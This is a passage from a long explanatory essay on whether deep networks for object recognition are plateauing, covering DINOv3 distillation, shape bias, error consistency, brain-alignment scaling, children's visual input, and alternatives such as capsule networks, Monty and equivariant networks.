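In DINOv3's first training phase, the network learns from a teacher that is a running average of the network's own earlier weights. For distillation, Siméoni and colleagues kept the same training objective but replaced the running average with the finished 7-billion-parameter network, whose weights stayed fixed. They trained several students at once so that the teacher processed each image only once for all of them. The table compares the results, with accuracy in percent in the last two columns.

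| Network | Parameters | Operations per image, in billions | ImageNet, ReaL labels | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 63 | 87.0 | 50.9 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3 | 64.1 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 90.2 | 74.8 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1,903 | 90.3 | 78.6 |
| Teacher | 6.7 billion | 14,515 | 90.4 | 79.0 |

The largest student, ViT-H+, uses 13% of the teacher's operations and scores almost as well on both tests. The smallest uses less than half a percent, and it loses only 3.4 points on ImageNet but 28 on ObjectNet. Testing it only on ImageNet would greatly overstate how much of the teacher's ability it keeps.

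Outside tests support the ImageNet figures. New linear probes described in *CanViT* (2026) matched or exceeded the published ReaL scores for all five of the smaller transformers, including one not shown here.

The students also show how much encoders have improved. The ViT-L student beats the full-size DINOv2 by more than 8 points on ObjectNet with about a quarter of the parameters. Distillation also worked on a different type of network, a convolutional one with 198 million parameters, which scored 65.2% on ObjectNet. The same design trained on labels scored 55.0% at its better image size.

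A good small encoder can also be trained without distillation. SigLIP 2, which learns from web text, scores 66.9% on ObjectNet at ViT-B size and 75.0% at ViT-L, slightly above the DINOv3 students.

Distillation only partly answers the cost argument, because someone first has to train the teacher. Thompson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for shrinking networks often leave the computation needed for training unchanged or increase it. Running a widely used encoder, however, soon takes more computation than training it did. Processing about 7 billion images with DINOv3's teacher takes roughly as many operations as training it did. At that scale, replacing the teacher with the distilled ViT-H+ saves almost as much computation as another training run would take.

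### Other forecasts about vision

François Chollet's remark about diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017 was right about the ImageNet contest. Between 2012 and 2015, each year's winning entry removed 29% to 47% of the remaining top-5 errors. From 2015 to 2017, the winning entries removed 37% in total. But the remark was a poor guide to recognition in general, because networks improved greatly on ObjectNet after 2019.

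The contest results also encouraged the opposite conclusion, that image recognition was nearly solved, because programs had passed the estimated human error rate. This was nearly true for ordinary photographs from the 1,000 categories, where obvious mistakes had become rare by 2022, but ObjectNet showed two years after the last contest that it was plainly wrong for household objects in unusual positions.

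In 2017, Google's researchers expected further gains from a billion images or more. In Google's later experiments, results on standard tests kept improving up to about 10 billion images and then barely changed. The researchers' optimism was therefore justified for roughly another thirtyfold increase in data.

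## Whether networks recognise objects as people do

Test scores measure how often a network is right, but not how it reaches its answers. Some critics argue that networks recognise objects in a different and more fragile way than people do, and that larger training sets hide this without correcting it. If they are right, the third premise could hold even while scores rise, because networks would fail only on images that the tests leave out.

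Researchers have compared networks with people on the same images to see whether a network relies on texture or shape, whether it fails on the same images as people, and how well its features predict brain activity.

### Texture or shape

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Both "cat" and "elephant" count as valid answers, and the shape bias is the share of these answers that follow the shape:

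shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have a shape bias of about 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Young children already show this preference. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested Swiss children from age four and found a shape bias between about 0.88 and 0.97 at every age.

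Standard networks trained on ImageNet rely much more on texture than people do. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with people. Transformers relied on shape more than most convolutional networks did, but no network relied on it as much as people did. Two years later, Huber and colleagues found that a network trained on 3.6 billion images also relied on shape less than people did.

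*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that the gap remained in newer models, including large vision-language models. But an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.94, within the human range, after training that imitated the development of infant vision, which starts blurred and faded and sharpens over the following months. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports that networks became better at recognising objects in degraded images when their training video went from blurred to sharp and from grey to coloured.

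With its usual training, the ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.32. One version of the infant-like training raised it to 0.73 at about the same accuracy, and another raised it to 0.82 but lowered accuracy by about 4.9%. Texture evidently helps to name objects, so a network with a more human shape bias isn't necessarily better at recognising them. The result also counts against the fourth premise, because presenting the training images differently gave a conventional network, still trained by backpropagation, the human-like shape bias that scale had not.

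Shape bias has problems as a measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise by either cue, for people as well as for networks. The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either object. A network that gives 60 shape answers and 20 texture answers to 100 images has a shape bias of 0.75, and so does one that gives 6 and 2, though the second recognises neither object in 92 of the images.

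### Agreement on which images are hard

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share predicted from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time should agree on 90.5% of images by chance. If they share half their errors, they agree on 95% of images and their error consistency is 0.47. If they share no errors, they agree on 90% and their error consistency is slightly below zero.

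Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects as people do, using 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 people, who chose among 16 categories. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, so people would probably have done better with more time.

Under these conditions, the best networks matched or beat people on most kinds of alteration. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall. This is strong evidence against the claim that networks remain fragile at scale, at least for this kind of distortion.

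However, networks still made different errors from people. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, where people were still more robust, the more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million images, made the most human-like errors. On the other 12 kinds of image, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors than the less accurate ones.

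Part of that gap may come from the formula. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* notes that the highest possible error consistency depends on how far apart the two accuracies are. If a network is right on 95% of images and people on 75%, they must disagree on at least 20%. Error consistency then can't exceed 0.27, even if people also fail on every image that the network gets wrong. A network can therefore look less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

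Networks agreed with each other much more than with people, even when they differed in architecture and training method. Geirhos and colleagues found that two quite different networks trained on the same images made more similar errors than two identical networks trained on very different images. They suspect that networks rely on shortcuts, which are patterns in a particular data set that happen to predict the label. If so, much of the difference from people would come from the training data more than from deep learning itself.

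Later work found further ways to bring the two closer. The 2026 paper's main finding is that low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail from images, makes networks behave more like people. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, examined the effect of scale by training more than 600 networks. They compared which objects networks and primates confuse with each other, a somewhat different measure from error consistency, and fitted this curve:

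agreement with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

*C* is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curve approaches perfect agreement, and Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that scaling current methods might be enough to get there. But because the exponent is so small, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. By this formula, a score of 0.8 would take more than 10,000 times the computing power used for DINOv3's main training run. That forecast is very uncertain, because the networks behind the curve learned from at most about 1.5 million images. Over the range they tested, though, agreement was still improving with scale.

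### Eight sets of brain recordings

Brain alignment is the third measure. Researchers show the same images to a network and to a person or monkey, then fit a linear mapping from the network's features to the recorded brain responses. They use the mapping to predict responses to images left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Because the recordings are noisy, they divide this correlation by the highest one the noise would allow. A score of 1 means the features predict everything predictable in the recordings.

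In the 2024 study, brain alignment levelled off at a fitted limit of 0.48 while agreement with behaviour kept rising. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) then tested whether this held across eight sets of recordings. Three came from electrodes in macaque brains. The other five came from people and were recorded using fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG and MEG, which pick up electrical and magnetic signals outside the skull.

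The group used the more than 600 networks from the earlier study, which ranged from AlexNet to transformers and had learned from between 565 and 1.4 million images. They fitted a curve of this form:

alignment = E − A · (X + X₀)^(−α)

This is the usual scaling law flipped so that the curve rises to a ceiling *E* instead of falling to the irreducible error. *A* and *α* replace *a* and *c*, and the offset *X₀* allows for a slow start. *X* is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the computing power.

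Alignment levelled off on all eight sets, whichever of the three quantities increased. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, whose benefit ran out sooner. The group also found that 12 public encoders left out of the fit followed the same curves, including some trained on more than 2 billion images and some trained on captions or on images alone. This makes the result more convincing than a fit to small networks alone would be.

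Architectures differed less in how well they predicted brain responses as they were trained on more images. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual cortex, predicted the responses well after training on few images, while transformers did poorly, but transformers could overtake it when both were trained on more.

### Why the brain plateau is not a recognition plateau

Some of the levelling-off comes from having too little brain data. Fitting the linear mapping takes many pairs of images and brain responses, and with too few, even perfect features would score poorly. When Gokce and colleagues used more pairs, alignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Adding pairs had a larger effect than either further pretraining or training on brain data. The table shows six of the eight sets, with the score from a linear mapping and the limit that the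 group's curves predict for unlimited pairs.

| Recordings | Subjects | Images | Alignment | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes (TVSD) | 2 macaques | 22,248 | 0.80 | above 0.9 |
| fMRI (NSD) | 8 people | 70,000 | 0.69 | about 0.8 |
| fMRI (THINGS) | 3 people | 8,640 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| MEG (THINGS) | 4 people | 22,248 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| EEG (THINGS-EEG2) | 10 people | 16,740 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
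| EEG (THINGS-EEG1) | 10 people | 22,248 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

A limit of 1.0 is a long extrapolation from scores below 0.5 and may well be too optimistic. But it means a low score on these sets doesn't prove that a network recognises objects differently from people.

The group also made the networks more brain-like by training them alternately on ImageNet and on brain recordings. On five of the six sets of recordings used for training, alignment rose with the number of recordings and showed no clear saturation. The gains usually carried over to other people, and even to other kinds of recording. They shrank substantially when the group shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, so the networks had learned something real about brain responses. Gokce and colleagues conclude that the plateau comes from the usual training signal rather than a fixed limit of the architecture.

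The gains in brain alignment were very small, though, and ImageNet accuracy fell in all five networks. For a small transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

The reverse also happens, and it matters more for the plateau argument. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP encoders have similar brain alignment but differ considerably on ObjectNet. The brain plateau means only that more training no longer makes the features better at predicting recorded responses to still pictures. That is a good reason to look for a new approach to modelling the visual cortex, but it doesn't show that object recognition needs one.

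### What a child sees

Children learn to recognise objects from far fewer labels than a network needs, but it is harder to count the images they see. Huber and colleagues estimated how long a child has been awake and how often the eyes settle on something new, about 2.6 times a second at age five. If each fixation counts as one image, a 13- to 15-year-old has seen about 779 million. The comparable network recognised about the same share of distorted images, roughly 65%, after processing 7.2 billion images (two passes through 3.6 billion). By this count, the network needed about nine times as much visual input.

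The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an image. Huber and colleagues consider 779 million an overestimate, because what people see often hardly changes from one fixation to the next. At one image per second, the total would be about a quarter of a billion. Yuille and Liu's estimate of a billion images a year is nearly 50 per waking second. A teenager would have seen more images than the network by that count.

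The children's results are better evidence of efficiency than these totals. Four- to six-year-olds were less accurate than adults, but noise and distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion. They did poorly mainly on a few categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%. So robustness seems to develop early and extend to new categories as children learn them. Networks trained on ImageNet were 15 to 30% less robust than these children, although by the higher estimates both had received roughly similar amounts of input.

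*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that brain responses of two-month-olds already distinguish categories of object. This doesn't prove that the categories are innate, because a two-month-old has been awake for about 2.5 million seconds, at 11.5 hours a day. That is about twice the number of training images in the ImageNet contest.

### Networks trained on children's video

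A more direct test is to train a network on what a child sees. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child's perspective. The best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture got the outline and colour of objects about right but struggled with finer details.

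*The BabyView dataset* (2024) introduced 868 hours of sharper recordings from children between six months and three years old. Performance on object recognition and other tasks rose with the amount of video but stayed relatively low. The number of images can't explain the poor results, because 868 hours at one frame per second is about 3 million images, more than twice the ImageNet contest's training set. Children's video is blurred and repetitive, and it shows the same few rooms.

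Toddlers see very few examples of most kinds of object, but they see those examples very often. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which draws on head-camera images of infants' mealtimes, proposes that this repetition helps infants generalise from so few examples.

One new training method loses much less performance on children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network called BabyZWM on the same 868 hours. The network receives one video frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few patches mainly show what has moved. To find the outline of a cup, the researchers shift one patch of it and see which other pixels the network predicts will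 move with it.

BabyZWM received no labels, but it tracked motion in real video almost as well as specialised supervised systems. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy and outlined objects about as well as systems trained on COCO's labels. A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child did almost as well on most tasks. These results show that deep networks can learn a good deal from a few months of a child's waking experience. They don't extend to object recognition in the sense used here, because Aw and colleagues left open how a child learns that a cup is called a cup.

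Learning names from such recordings is difficult because what people say often doesn't match what the child sees. A parent may say "ball" while the child is looking at the floor. Networks trained on SAYCam have learned some links between words and objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes a larger test of this, with all three children and seven times as much transcribed speech as before. But Lin, Rust and colleagues, in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), found that current methods for learning from images and text together depend on captions that closely match the picture, and make poor use of the looser connection in children's recordings. Children learn from this kind of input, so the efficiency gap in naming objects is still wide.

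This supports the critics' complaint that networks need too much data, but it isn't evidence of a plateau, because a method can use data inefficiently and still improve with more images.

### Whether a recogniser has to resemble a person

Noisy Student shows that a network can be more accurate than people and still make different errors. For someone sorting photographs, only the accuracy matters. Different errors can even be an advantage, because they make the network more useful for checking a person's judgments. If a person and a network each misjudge 5% of images and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If half their errors coincide, both are wrong on 2.5%. The similarity of errors among networks is more worrying, because it makes one network a poor check on another.

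Similarity to human recognition matters more when people have to anticipate a network's failures. A driver knows that fog makes a cyclist hard to see, but has no such intuition about a patch of texture that confuses a network.

Adversarial images are the clearest case. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but the network gives a wrong answer. One standard technique, the fast gradient sign method, uses the same calculation as training but applies it to the image instead of the weights:

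new image = image + ε · sign(slope of the error with respect to each pixel value)

Every colour value in the image changes by the same tiny amount *ε*, in whichever direction increases the error. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each change raises the score of a wrong category by 0.0001, together they raise it by about 15. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.04. A network that copes well with random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate change of the same size.

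Geirhos and colleagues did not include adversarial attacks in their 17 tests, so their finding that large training sets make networks robust doesn't apply to these attacks. They did test five networks trained on adversarial images. These networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others, which made them more like people by that measure, and the bias grew with the amount of adversarial training. But they coped badly with changes that hardly trouble a person. The more adversarial training they had, the worse they did on ordinary distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

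Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others too, so an attacker may not need access to the target system. This matters little for a photo album, but it is a serious problem for a filter that blocks banned images, because people actively try to get past it.

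## Successors built on parts, poses and three-dimensional models

The critics' fifth premise is that some other approach would succeed where deep learning fails. The most radical candidates change how a system represents objects. In an ordinary encoder's features, no single number has to represent a part, an angle or a shape. Capsule networks, generative models, the Thousand Brains system Monty and symmetry-based networks all build in some of that structure. Their designers hope this will let a system recognise an object in positions and surroundings not seen in training, which would answer the argument from combinations. One of these approaches has to work on ordinary photographs to support the premise.

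### Capsule networks

Hinton proposed capsule networks to address the worry, cited by Marcus, that handling new viewpoints takes exponentially growing resources. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton explained in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) that treating rotation, size and skew the way convolution treats shifts would require a copy of each filter for every combination of the three, or 1,000 copies with ten steps for each.

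Their solution is the capsule, a small group of artificial neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, is the probability that a particular part or object is present. Its direction encodes the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

An image first passes through ordinary convolutional layers, which feed the capsules for parts. Each part capsule then predicts the pose of every whole it might belong to, by multiplying its own vector *u* by a learned matrix *W*:

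prediction = W · u

The matrix stores how the part sits in the whole, for instance that a handle is on the side of a mug. If the mug turns, the predictions from all its parts should turn with it and still agree. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) contrasts this with networks that only detect whether the parts are present somewhere in the image.

A procedure called routing by agreement decides which whole each part belongs to. Every part divides its output among the possible wholes, equally at first. The program adds up the predictions that reach a whole, weighted by these shares, and shrinks the sum *s* to a length below 1:

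v = |s|² / (1 + |s|²) · s / |s|

It then takes the scalar product of each prediction and the result *v*, and adds it to the part's score for that whole. The product is large if the two vectors point the same way. The new shares are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

Suppose the image contains a handle and a cylinder, which could form a mug or a saucepan. In this invented example, both parts predict the vector (2, 0) for a mug. For a saucepan, the handle predicts (0, 2) and the cylinder predicts (0, −2), so their predictions conflict about which way up it is.

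In the first round, each part sends half of its output to each whole. The sum for the mug is (2, 0), which shrinks to a length of 0.8. The predictions for the saucepan cancel out. Each part's score for the mug rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and its score for the saucepan stays at zero, so the mug's share of each part's output becomes e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1), or 0.83.

| Round | Share sent to the mug | Length of the mug's vector | Length of the saucepan's vector |
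|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

Sabour and colleagues tested the idea mainly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their capsule network had an error of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. Routing contributed little to this improvement. Increasing it from one round to three lowered the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, but only when the network was also trained to redraw the digit.

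Routing mattered much more when two digits overlapped. The capsule network's error was 5.2% with three rounds of routing and 7.5% with one. A convolutional network with twice as many parameters had an error of 8.1%.

The best evidence on viewpoint comes from a test that trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits that were only shifted, then tested them on digits that were slightly rotated and stretched. Both networks got 99.2% of shifted digits right, but on the distorted digits the capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%. The capsule network generalised better to unfamiliar poses but still failed on about a fifth of the distorted digits.

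The advantage disappeared on photographs. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues explained that a capsule network does best when it can account for everything in the picture, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. The same explanation applies to most photographs.

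Routing also required a lot of computation, and *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) reported that it was too slow in training and use for large tasks such as ImageNet. The original network has 1,152 part capsules and 10 digit classes, so it computes 11,520 predictions for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The same design with 1,000 categories and images of 224 by 224 pixels would compute about 346 million. A practical version would shrink the image first, but then the capsules would have less detail about the parts.

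In 2017, Sabour and colleagues compared capsules to the recurrent networks used for speech at the start of the century, which needed many small improvements before they overtook an established technology. Nine years later, the leading image encoders are transformers. Like capsule routing, their attention mechanism weights information using scalar products and exponentials, so this part of routing is now widespread in computer vision, but without the explicit poses that capsules were designed to represent.

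### Recognising an object by explaining the image

A generative model describes how an object produces an image, and recognition runs this description backwards. For each candidate object, the program asks how probable the observed image would be if that object were there:

P(object | image) ∝ P(image | object) · P(object)

An ordinary classifier learns the left side directly. A generative model computes it from the right side, which requires searching through possible poses, backgrounds and hidden parts, but the model can then identify which parts of the image belong to the object as well as name it.

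The best-known example is the recursive cortical network from the company Vicarious. Vicarious says the model starts with "scaffolding", or structure that is supplied by the designers rather than learned. The network treats an object's contours separately from its surface, and the object separately from the background. It recognises objects by message passing, in which neighbouring parts of the model repeatedly update each other's probabilities.

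Vicarious tried a generative model on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to tell people from programs. The letters touch and overlap, so a program can't easily separate them before reading them, or vice versa. A generative model does both at once, because explaining the picture well requires working out which lines belong to which letter.

*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* reports that the network broke these CAPTCHAs and that it beat deep networks on a difficult test of reading text in photographs, with 300 times less training data. Vicarious announced the CAPTCHA result in 2013, but critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they believed it, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2017.

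A 300-fold saving in data is substantial, since for a deep network with a scaling exponent of 0.3, 300 times as much data would cut the excess error to less than a fifth. But text suits this method unusually well. There are only a few dozen characters, and outline alone defines a letter, whatever its colour or texture. A dog has no fixed outline, and its coat is often the best clue to its breed. Vicarious reported good results on other vision tasks too, but no comparable result on a broad test such as ImageNet seems to have followed.

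Yuille's group at Johns Hopkins University combined the two approaches to recognise objects partly hidden behind something else. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a standard convolutional network still extracts the features, but a generative model of parts replaces the final layers, which would normally turn those features into category scores.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the model of a car predicts certain features in ten regions of the image. A region that shows them adds 2 points to the score for "car", and a region that doesn't subtracts 3. If a tree covers four of the regions, the score is 12 − 12 = 0. If the program can instead mark regions as hidden, at a penalty of half a point each, the score becomes 12 − 2 = 10, and the program has also located the tree. The penalty has to be set correctly, because if it is too small, the program can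 accept a wrong answer by marking every region that contradicts it as hidden.

In the group's experiments, a standard network did not reliably classify partly hidden objects, even after training on heavily hidden ones. The combined model classified partly hidden objects better and remained accurate on fully visible ones. It could also locate the covering object, although its training labels gave only the category.

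In *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (2019), Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues had already reported leading results for models trained without any hidden objects. Their original version located the covering object poorly. They improved it by changing how the model describes the probability of each feature, which also let them train the whole system together.

A second paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), moved from classification to detection. It found that a detector has to represent an object separately from its surroundings to find it reliably when it is partly hidden. It also found that classifying an object conflicts with locating what covers it, because classification works best with features that stay the same when the object is covered, while locating the cover requires features that change.

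This work supports what Yuille and Liu proposed in 2018, at least for hidden objects. It is weaker evidence for a new foundation, because most of the system is still a deep network that learns by backpropagation. The comparisons also date from 2019 and 2020, so they can't show whether an encoder like DINOv3, trained on more than a billion images, would still gain from replacing its final layers with a generative model.

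### Monty and the Thousand Brains approach

The Thousand Brains Project, led by the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, departs furthest from deep learning. It builds on the theory that the neocortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects from its own small part of the sensory input. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) call the project's principles fundamentally different from those of deep learning in *The Thousand Brains Project*. The project's open-source system, Monty, doesn't use backpropagation.

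Monty senses an object through a small window of 64 by 64 pixels with colour and depth. From each view it computes where the visible patch of surface is, which way it faces and how it curves. In training, a learning module needs only one view of a place to store these observations at the matching point in a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object.

To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation *R* and a location on that object. When the sensor moves, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

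new location = old location + R⁻¹ · movement

*R*⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Suppose the sensor is on a curved wall and moves a few centimetres to the right. It should now meet a handle if the object is a mug with its handle on that side, but not if the object is a soup can. Each hypothesis gains or loses evidence depending on how well its prediction fits what the sensor detects. A surface that faces the wrong way can lower the evidence but a wrong colour can't, so the designers built in a preference for shape.

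Several modules with neighbouring sensors can also vote by exchanging their hypotheses, corrected for the distance between the sensors. This lets them reach an answer after fewer movements. The output is the object's name and rotation.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, which it had learned from 14 rotations each.

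| Test condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% |
| New rotations, noisy sensors, every object blue | 73.1% |

The last result shows that Monty relies largely on shape, as people do. A box of sugar and a box of crackers differ mainly in their printing, so no system could be expected to keep its full accuracy here.

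To compare Monty with deep learning, the group used vision transformers with about 86 million parameters. One started from random weights, and another had been pretrained on 14 million images. Both received depth as well as colour. For this test, Monty could only turn its sensor in place, so that it saw no more of each object than the transformers did.

| | Monty | Transformer from scratch | Pretrained transformer |
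|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training images | none | none | 14 million |
| Accuracy after one view per object | about 50% | about 30% | similar to Monty |
| Training operations, relative to Monty | 1 | about 34,000 | about 528 million |

(The paper prints the middle figure as "34,0000", but its counts of images and training passes imply 34,000.)

The pretrained transformer learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but it was much worse at judging their rotation. When the two systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, but the transformer largely forgot the earlier objects because training on each new one changed weights that the others depended on.

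The ratio of 528 million attributes all the computation used in pretraining to learning 77 objects, although the same network can serve thousands of other tasks. Adapting it to the household objects took a third as many training passes as starting from scratch. If pretraining is excluded, Monty's advantage is still about 11,000-fold. This advantage comes from storing observations directly instead of repeatedly adjusting millions of weights.

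The transformers also trained without data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, such as turned or cropped ones. Leadholm and colleagues left it out so that all the systems had the same data. But augmentation is standard in deep learning and the usual way to teach a network about the changes of position that Monty's design handles from the start.

A larger problem for the plateau argument is that Monty recognised individual objects. The mug in the test was the one it had learned, alone in an empty scene. ImageNet requires a program to recognise mugs it has never seen, on cluttered tables, from a flat photograph without depth. It includes dogs and sidewinders, which have no single rigid shape. The work needed for each recognition also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. Leadholm and colleagues hope that modules will later share parts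 between objects, which would reduce this work, but they have not demonstrated this.

They also wrote that they did not mean to present Monty as better than all other learning systems. The Thousand Brains Project was less careful when it announced the paper to its community, writing that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". At naming objects, Monty outperformed only the transformers without pretraining.

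*Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (Goria, 2026) extends Monty by adding the laws of motion, so that the way an object flies through the air counts as evidence of what it is. The extended system was tested in simulation on four boxes that looked identical but had a weight hidden in different places. After three throws, it identified the box correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the same physical law ran in a separate module that used Monty's hypotheses only once, accuracy was 68%. No camera could distinguish these boxes at rest, so the extension adds to what recognition can do. The paper does not compare the system with a deep network on images, and the 2025 study still seems to be the main one that makes such a comparison.

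### Networks with built-in symmetry

The fourth approach keeps deep learning and restricts what the network can compute. A network *f* is equivariant to a change *g*, such as a rotation, if changing the input changes the output in the corresponding way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Convolution already has this property for shifts. A designer can extend it to quarter turns by applying every filter in four orientations. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the same four responses appear in a different order. The largest of the four therefore stays the same (invariance), so a network that has learned to recognise an upright cup also recognises one lying on its side.

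This works less well for changes in viewpoint. Turning a photograph only rearranges its pixels, but turning a mug can reveal a hidden handle, and no fixed operation on a photograph taken before the turn can produce the one taken after it. Exact symmetry is therefore possible for satellite images, three-dimensional scans and other data with no hidden sides or preferred direction, but not for the sofa seen from above that Yuille and Liu's detector had trouble with. Too much symmetry can also cause errors, because a network that ignores rotation completely can't tell a 6 from a 9.

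Medical scans suit networks with built-in symmetry. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) describes a network that outlines brain tumours and has built-in symmetry to changes of size. It averaged 0.88 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outline, compared with 0.85 for a standard network trained with augmentation, though scores varied by more than 0.1 around both averages. Its advantage was considerably larger with few training scans.

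It is harder to say whether such an advantage lasts as data grows. Many expect a network with enough examples to learn the symmetry by itself. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this by training two kinds of transformer on simulations of rigid objects moving and colliding. Only one had symmetry to rotations, reflections and shifts in three dimensions. Given a scene at two moments, each had to predict the position of every object at a third.

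With little data, the symmetric network was clearly better. The ordinary network matched it when trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes, provided it made thousands of passes through them. Such augmentation can therefore replace built-in symmetry as a way to reduce the amount of data a network needs.

It did not save computing power. With practically unlimited data, the best error for a computing budget of *C* operations was

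ordinary network: error = 1.03 · C^(−0.268)

symmetric network: error = 0.14 · C^(−0.236)

Across the range tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the symmetric network had about half the error of an ordinary network. By the first formula, an ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computing power to match it. The symmetric network's error is lower but doesn't fall faster as computing power increases. Well-chosen training images seem to have a similar effect, lowering the curve without making it steeper.

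The fitted advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the bottom of the range to 1.8 at the top, though the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage could be constant. If the trend is real, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, thousands of times as many as DINOv3's main training run used. The practical gain may already be smaller, because these are theoretical operation counts. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the symmetric one used the hardware less efficiently.

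*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) found that augmentation beat built-in invariance on smaller data sets, nearly the reverse of the common expectation, and that the benefits of the two changed in opposite directions as the data grew. Apart from teaching symmetries, augmentation also helped by making training settle on solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The tumour study, however, found built-in symmetry most useful with little data, even compared with a network trained with augmentation, so which works better probably depends on how exactly the symmetry fits the task.

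Developers of some of the largest systems have decided against building in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Its developers used data augmentation instead of built-in symmetry, although a molecule has no preferred direction. In image recognition, transformers have replaced convolutional networks for most tasks, even though convolution builds in the most useful symmetry, symmetry under shifts. With enough training images, networks evidently work with less built-in symmetry.

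### Has any of them matched large networks on ordinary photographs?

None of the four seems to have done so. The table lists each one's clearest advantage over a deep network and its result on the broadest relevant test.

| Approach | Clearest advantage | Broadest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Overlapping and distorted digits | CIFAR-10, 10 categories | Level with early convolutional networks |
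| Recursive cortical network | CAPTCHAs and text, with little data | Text in photographs | Ahead of the deep networks of 2017 |
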